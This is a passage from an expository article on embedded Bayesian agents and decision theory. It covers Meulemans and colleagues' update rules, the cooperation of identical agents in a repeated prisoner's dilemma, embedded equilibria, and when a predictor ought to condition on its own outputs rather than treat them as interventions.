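They describe another mixture that keeps the joint hypotheses but reweights them only by how well they predict percepts. The action still helps predict the next percept within each hypothesis, but it no longer counts as evidence for or against the hypothesis. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's or joint AIXI's mixture does, so it avoids joint AIXI's failure in the copying environment.

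### Agents that update on their own actions by design

Meulemans and colleagues build on two earlier ways of letting an agent reason about itself. Self-AIXI, from 2023, predicts its own behaviour but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from those about the environment, so it can't treat its own actions as evidence about the environment. A reflective oracle, introduced in 2015, is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Its answers are fixed points, and using the oracle lets an agent consider hypotheses in which the environment contains other agents like itself.

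The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues have hypotheses about whole universes, each of which specifies how the agent acts as well as how its environment responds. After an action a and a percept e, the two kinds of agent update as follows:

| Agent | Updated weight of a hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Decoupled | old weight × P(e \| hypothesis, history, a) |
| Embedded | old weight × P(a \| hypothesis, history) × P(e \| hypothesis, history, a) |

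The embedded rule includes an extra factor that an intervention drops. The agents keep it deliberately, because similar agents tend to act alike in similar situations. They then choose actions by action-evidential decision theory.

The agent's predictions are only guaranteed to converge to the truth if it has a grain of truth, meaning that its prior gives the true universe positive weight. This is difficult to arrange because the true universe includes the agent. Changing the agent's hypotheses or their weights changes its behaviour, and the resulting universe may no longer be among the hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues construct sets of hypotheses that avoid this problem, one with reflective oracles and one with a similar device of their own. None of the resulting agents is computable, and the authors expect any practical approximation, such as a neural network, to lack a grain of truth.

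They show how two such agents can learn to cooperate. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. They are identical but don't know it. Each starts with a probability α that the other has the same policy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let mₖ be the prior probability that a policy defects in all of the first k rounds if its opponent does too. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

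α / (α + (1 − α) × mₖ)

Each agent starts cooperating when this exceeds one half. With α = 0.2 and invented values for mₖ, the probability develops like this:

| Rounds of mutual defection | mₖ | Probability that the other is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

The agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth. If mₖ never fell below 0.25, they would defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because a universe with two identical agents takes fewer words to describe than one with two different agents.

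A decoupled agent can reach the same cooperation by believing that its environment copies its actions. This belief is mistaken, since neither player causes the other's move, but it leads to correct forecasts.

### Equilibria and untested beliefs

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could gain 1 by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also agree on what would follow from actions they never take. They can agree that a copy would have changed its choice too, so mutual cooperation qualifies.

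In repeated games where every agent sees all moves and knows its own payoffs, embedded agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all start with the same distribution over universes, their behaviour also comes close to that of an embedded equilibrium. Both theorems require the agents to give every action positive probability, since conditioning on an action with zero probability is undefined.

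The guarantee becomes very weak when agents have to learn their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent may believe that any departure from its habits would be disastrous, and because it never departs from them, it never sees evidence against the belief. Decoupled agents have the same problem, but treating actions as evidence may make it worse, because an embedded agent can take its own unusual action as a sign that it lives in a bad universe.

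### Whose choices the distribution describes

These results suggest a way to reconcile the case for intervening with the case for conditioning. Conditioning is sound when the learned distribution correctly describes how the predictor itself chooses, but misleads when it describes how someone else chooses. Meulemans and colleagues similarly consider do() correct for an agent that acts on a system from outside, and conditioning correct when the modelled universe includes the agent's own deliberation.

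The proposal can be tested on the two-box problem and on the developer's models that each play against a copy:

| Output and training records | Forecast | Conditioning | Intervening | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a box, records of the expert | prize | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opens a box, records of its own guesses | prize | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperates, records of models playing their copies | copy cooperates | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
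| Cooperates, records of unrelated people | copy cooperates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

The last row assumes that the people cooperated half the time, independently of each other. Conditioning gives the right answer in both rows where the records describe the model's own choices, but intervening does so in only one. When the records describe other people's choices, intervening corrects the false confidence about the prize, but it can't add a correlation that is missing from the records.

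A predictor that is unsure whose choices its distribution describes can sometimes find out. Suppose it gives equal weight to a universe in which its choices are informed and always find the prize, and one in which they are blind guesses. After opening a box, it expects a prize with probability 0.75, which is too high because it is in fact guessing. When it first finds a frog instead, it can rule out the informed universe, and its forecasts are correct from then on. A predictor that considers only the informed universe lacks a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true universe no weight, so it has no sound way to interpret the frog.

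To count as evidence, the output must also come from the process the distribution describes. If an operator inserts "cooperate" into one copy's turn, that doesn't make the other copy more likely to cooperate. Even a model that predicts its own behaviour perfectly has to treat the inserted word as an intervention.

In the toxoplasmosis problem, the 8% infection rate among people who leave the kitten alone comes from people whose urges influenced their decisions. An agent that refuses every kitten because of this statistic would refuse whether or not it was infected, so 20% of such agents would be infected. The agent assumes that a correlation in other people's choices also holds for its own, just as the model does with the expert's choices in the two-box problem.

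The twin prisoner's dilemma can't be resolved this way. Suppose an agent has cooperated and a bystander offers it a bet on what its exact copy did. A causal theorist and an evidential theorist should both bet that the copy cooperated, but the causal theorist still denies that this forecast was a reason to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential theorist, because ignoring the correlation leads to a lower payoff. Everitt and colleagues also judge theories by their payoffs, but conclude that neither is adequate, since causal agents do worse in Newcomb's problem and evidential agents in the kitten case.

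The agreement about forecasts covers only actions that the agent sometimes takes. If the agent always defects, the record has no cases of what its copy does when the agent cooperates, so even a perfect fit to the record does not determine that conditional probability. But to choose, the agent must consider actions it never takes. Two agents can therefore make identical, correct forecasts of everything that happens and still disagree about what would happen if they acted differently.

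How much this matters depends on how the system uses the predictor. Ordinary sampling doesn't rank outputs by their consequences, so it needs no decision theory. An inspector can check the model's forecasts by letting many pairs of copies play each other. For each choice a copy makes, the inspector compares the model's probability that the other copy cooperates with how often it does. Developers of a planner that ranks possible outputs by their predicted results have to choose between P(e | a) and P(e | do(a)).
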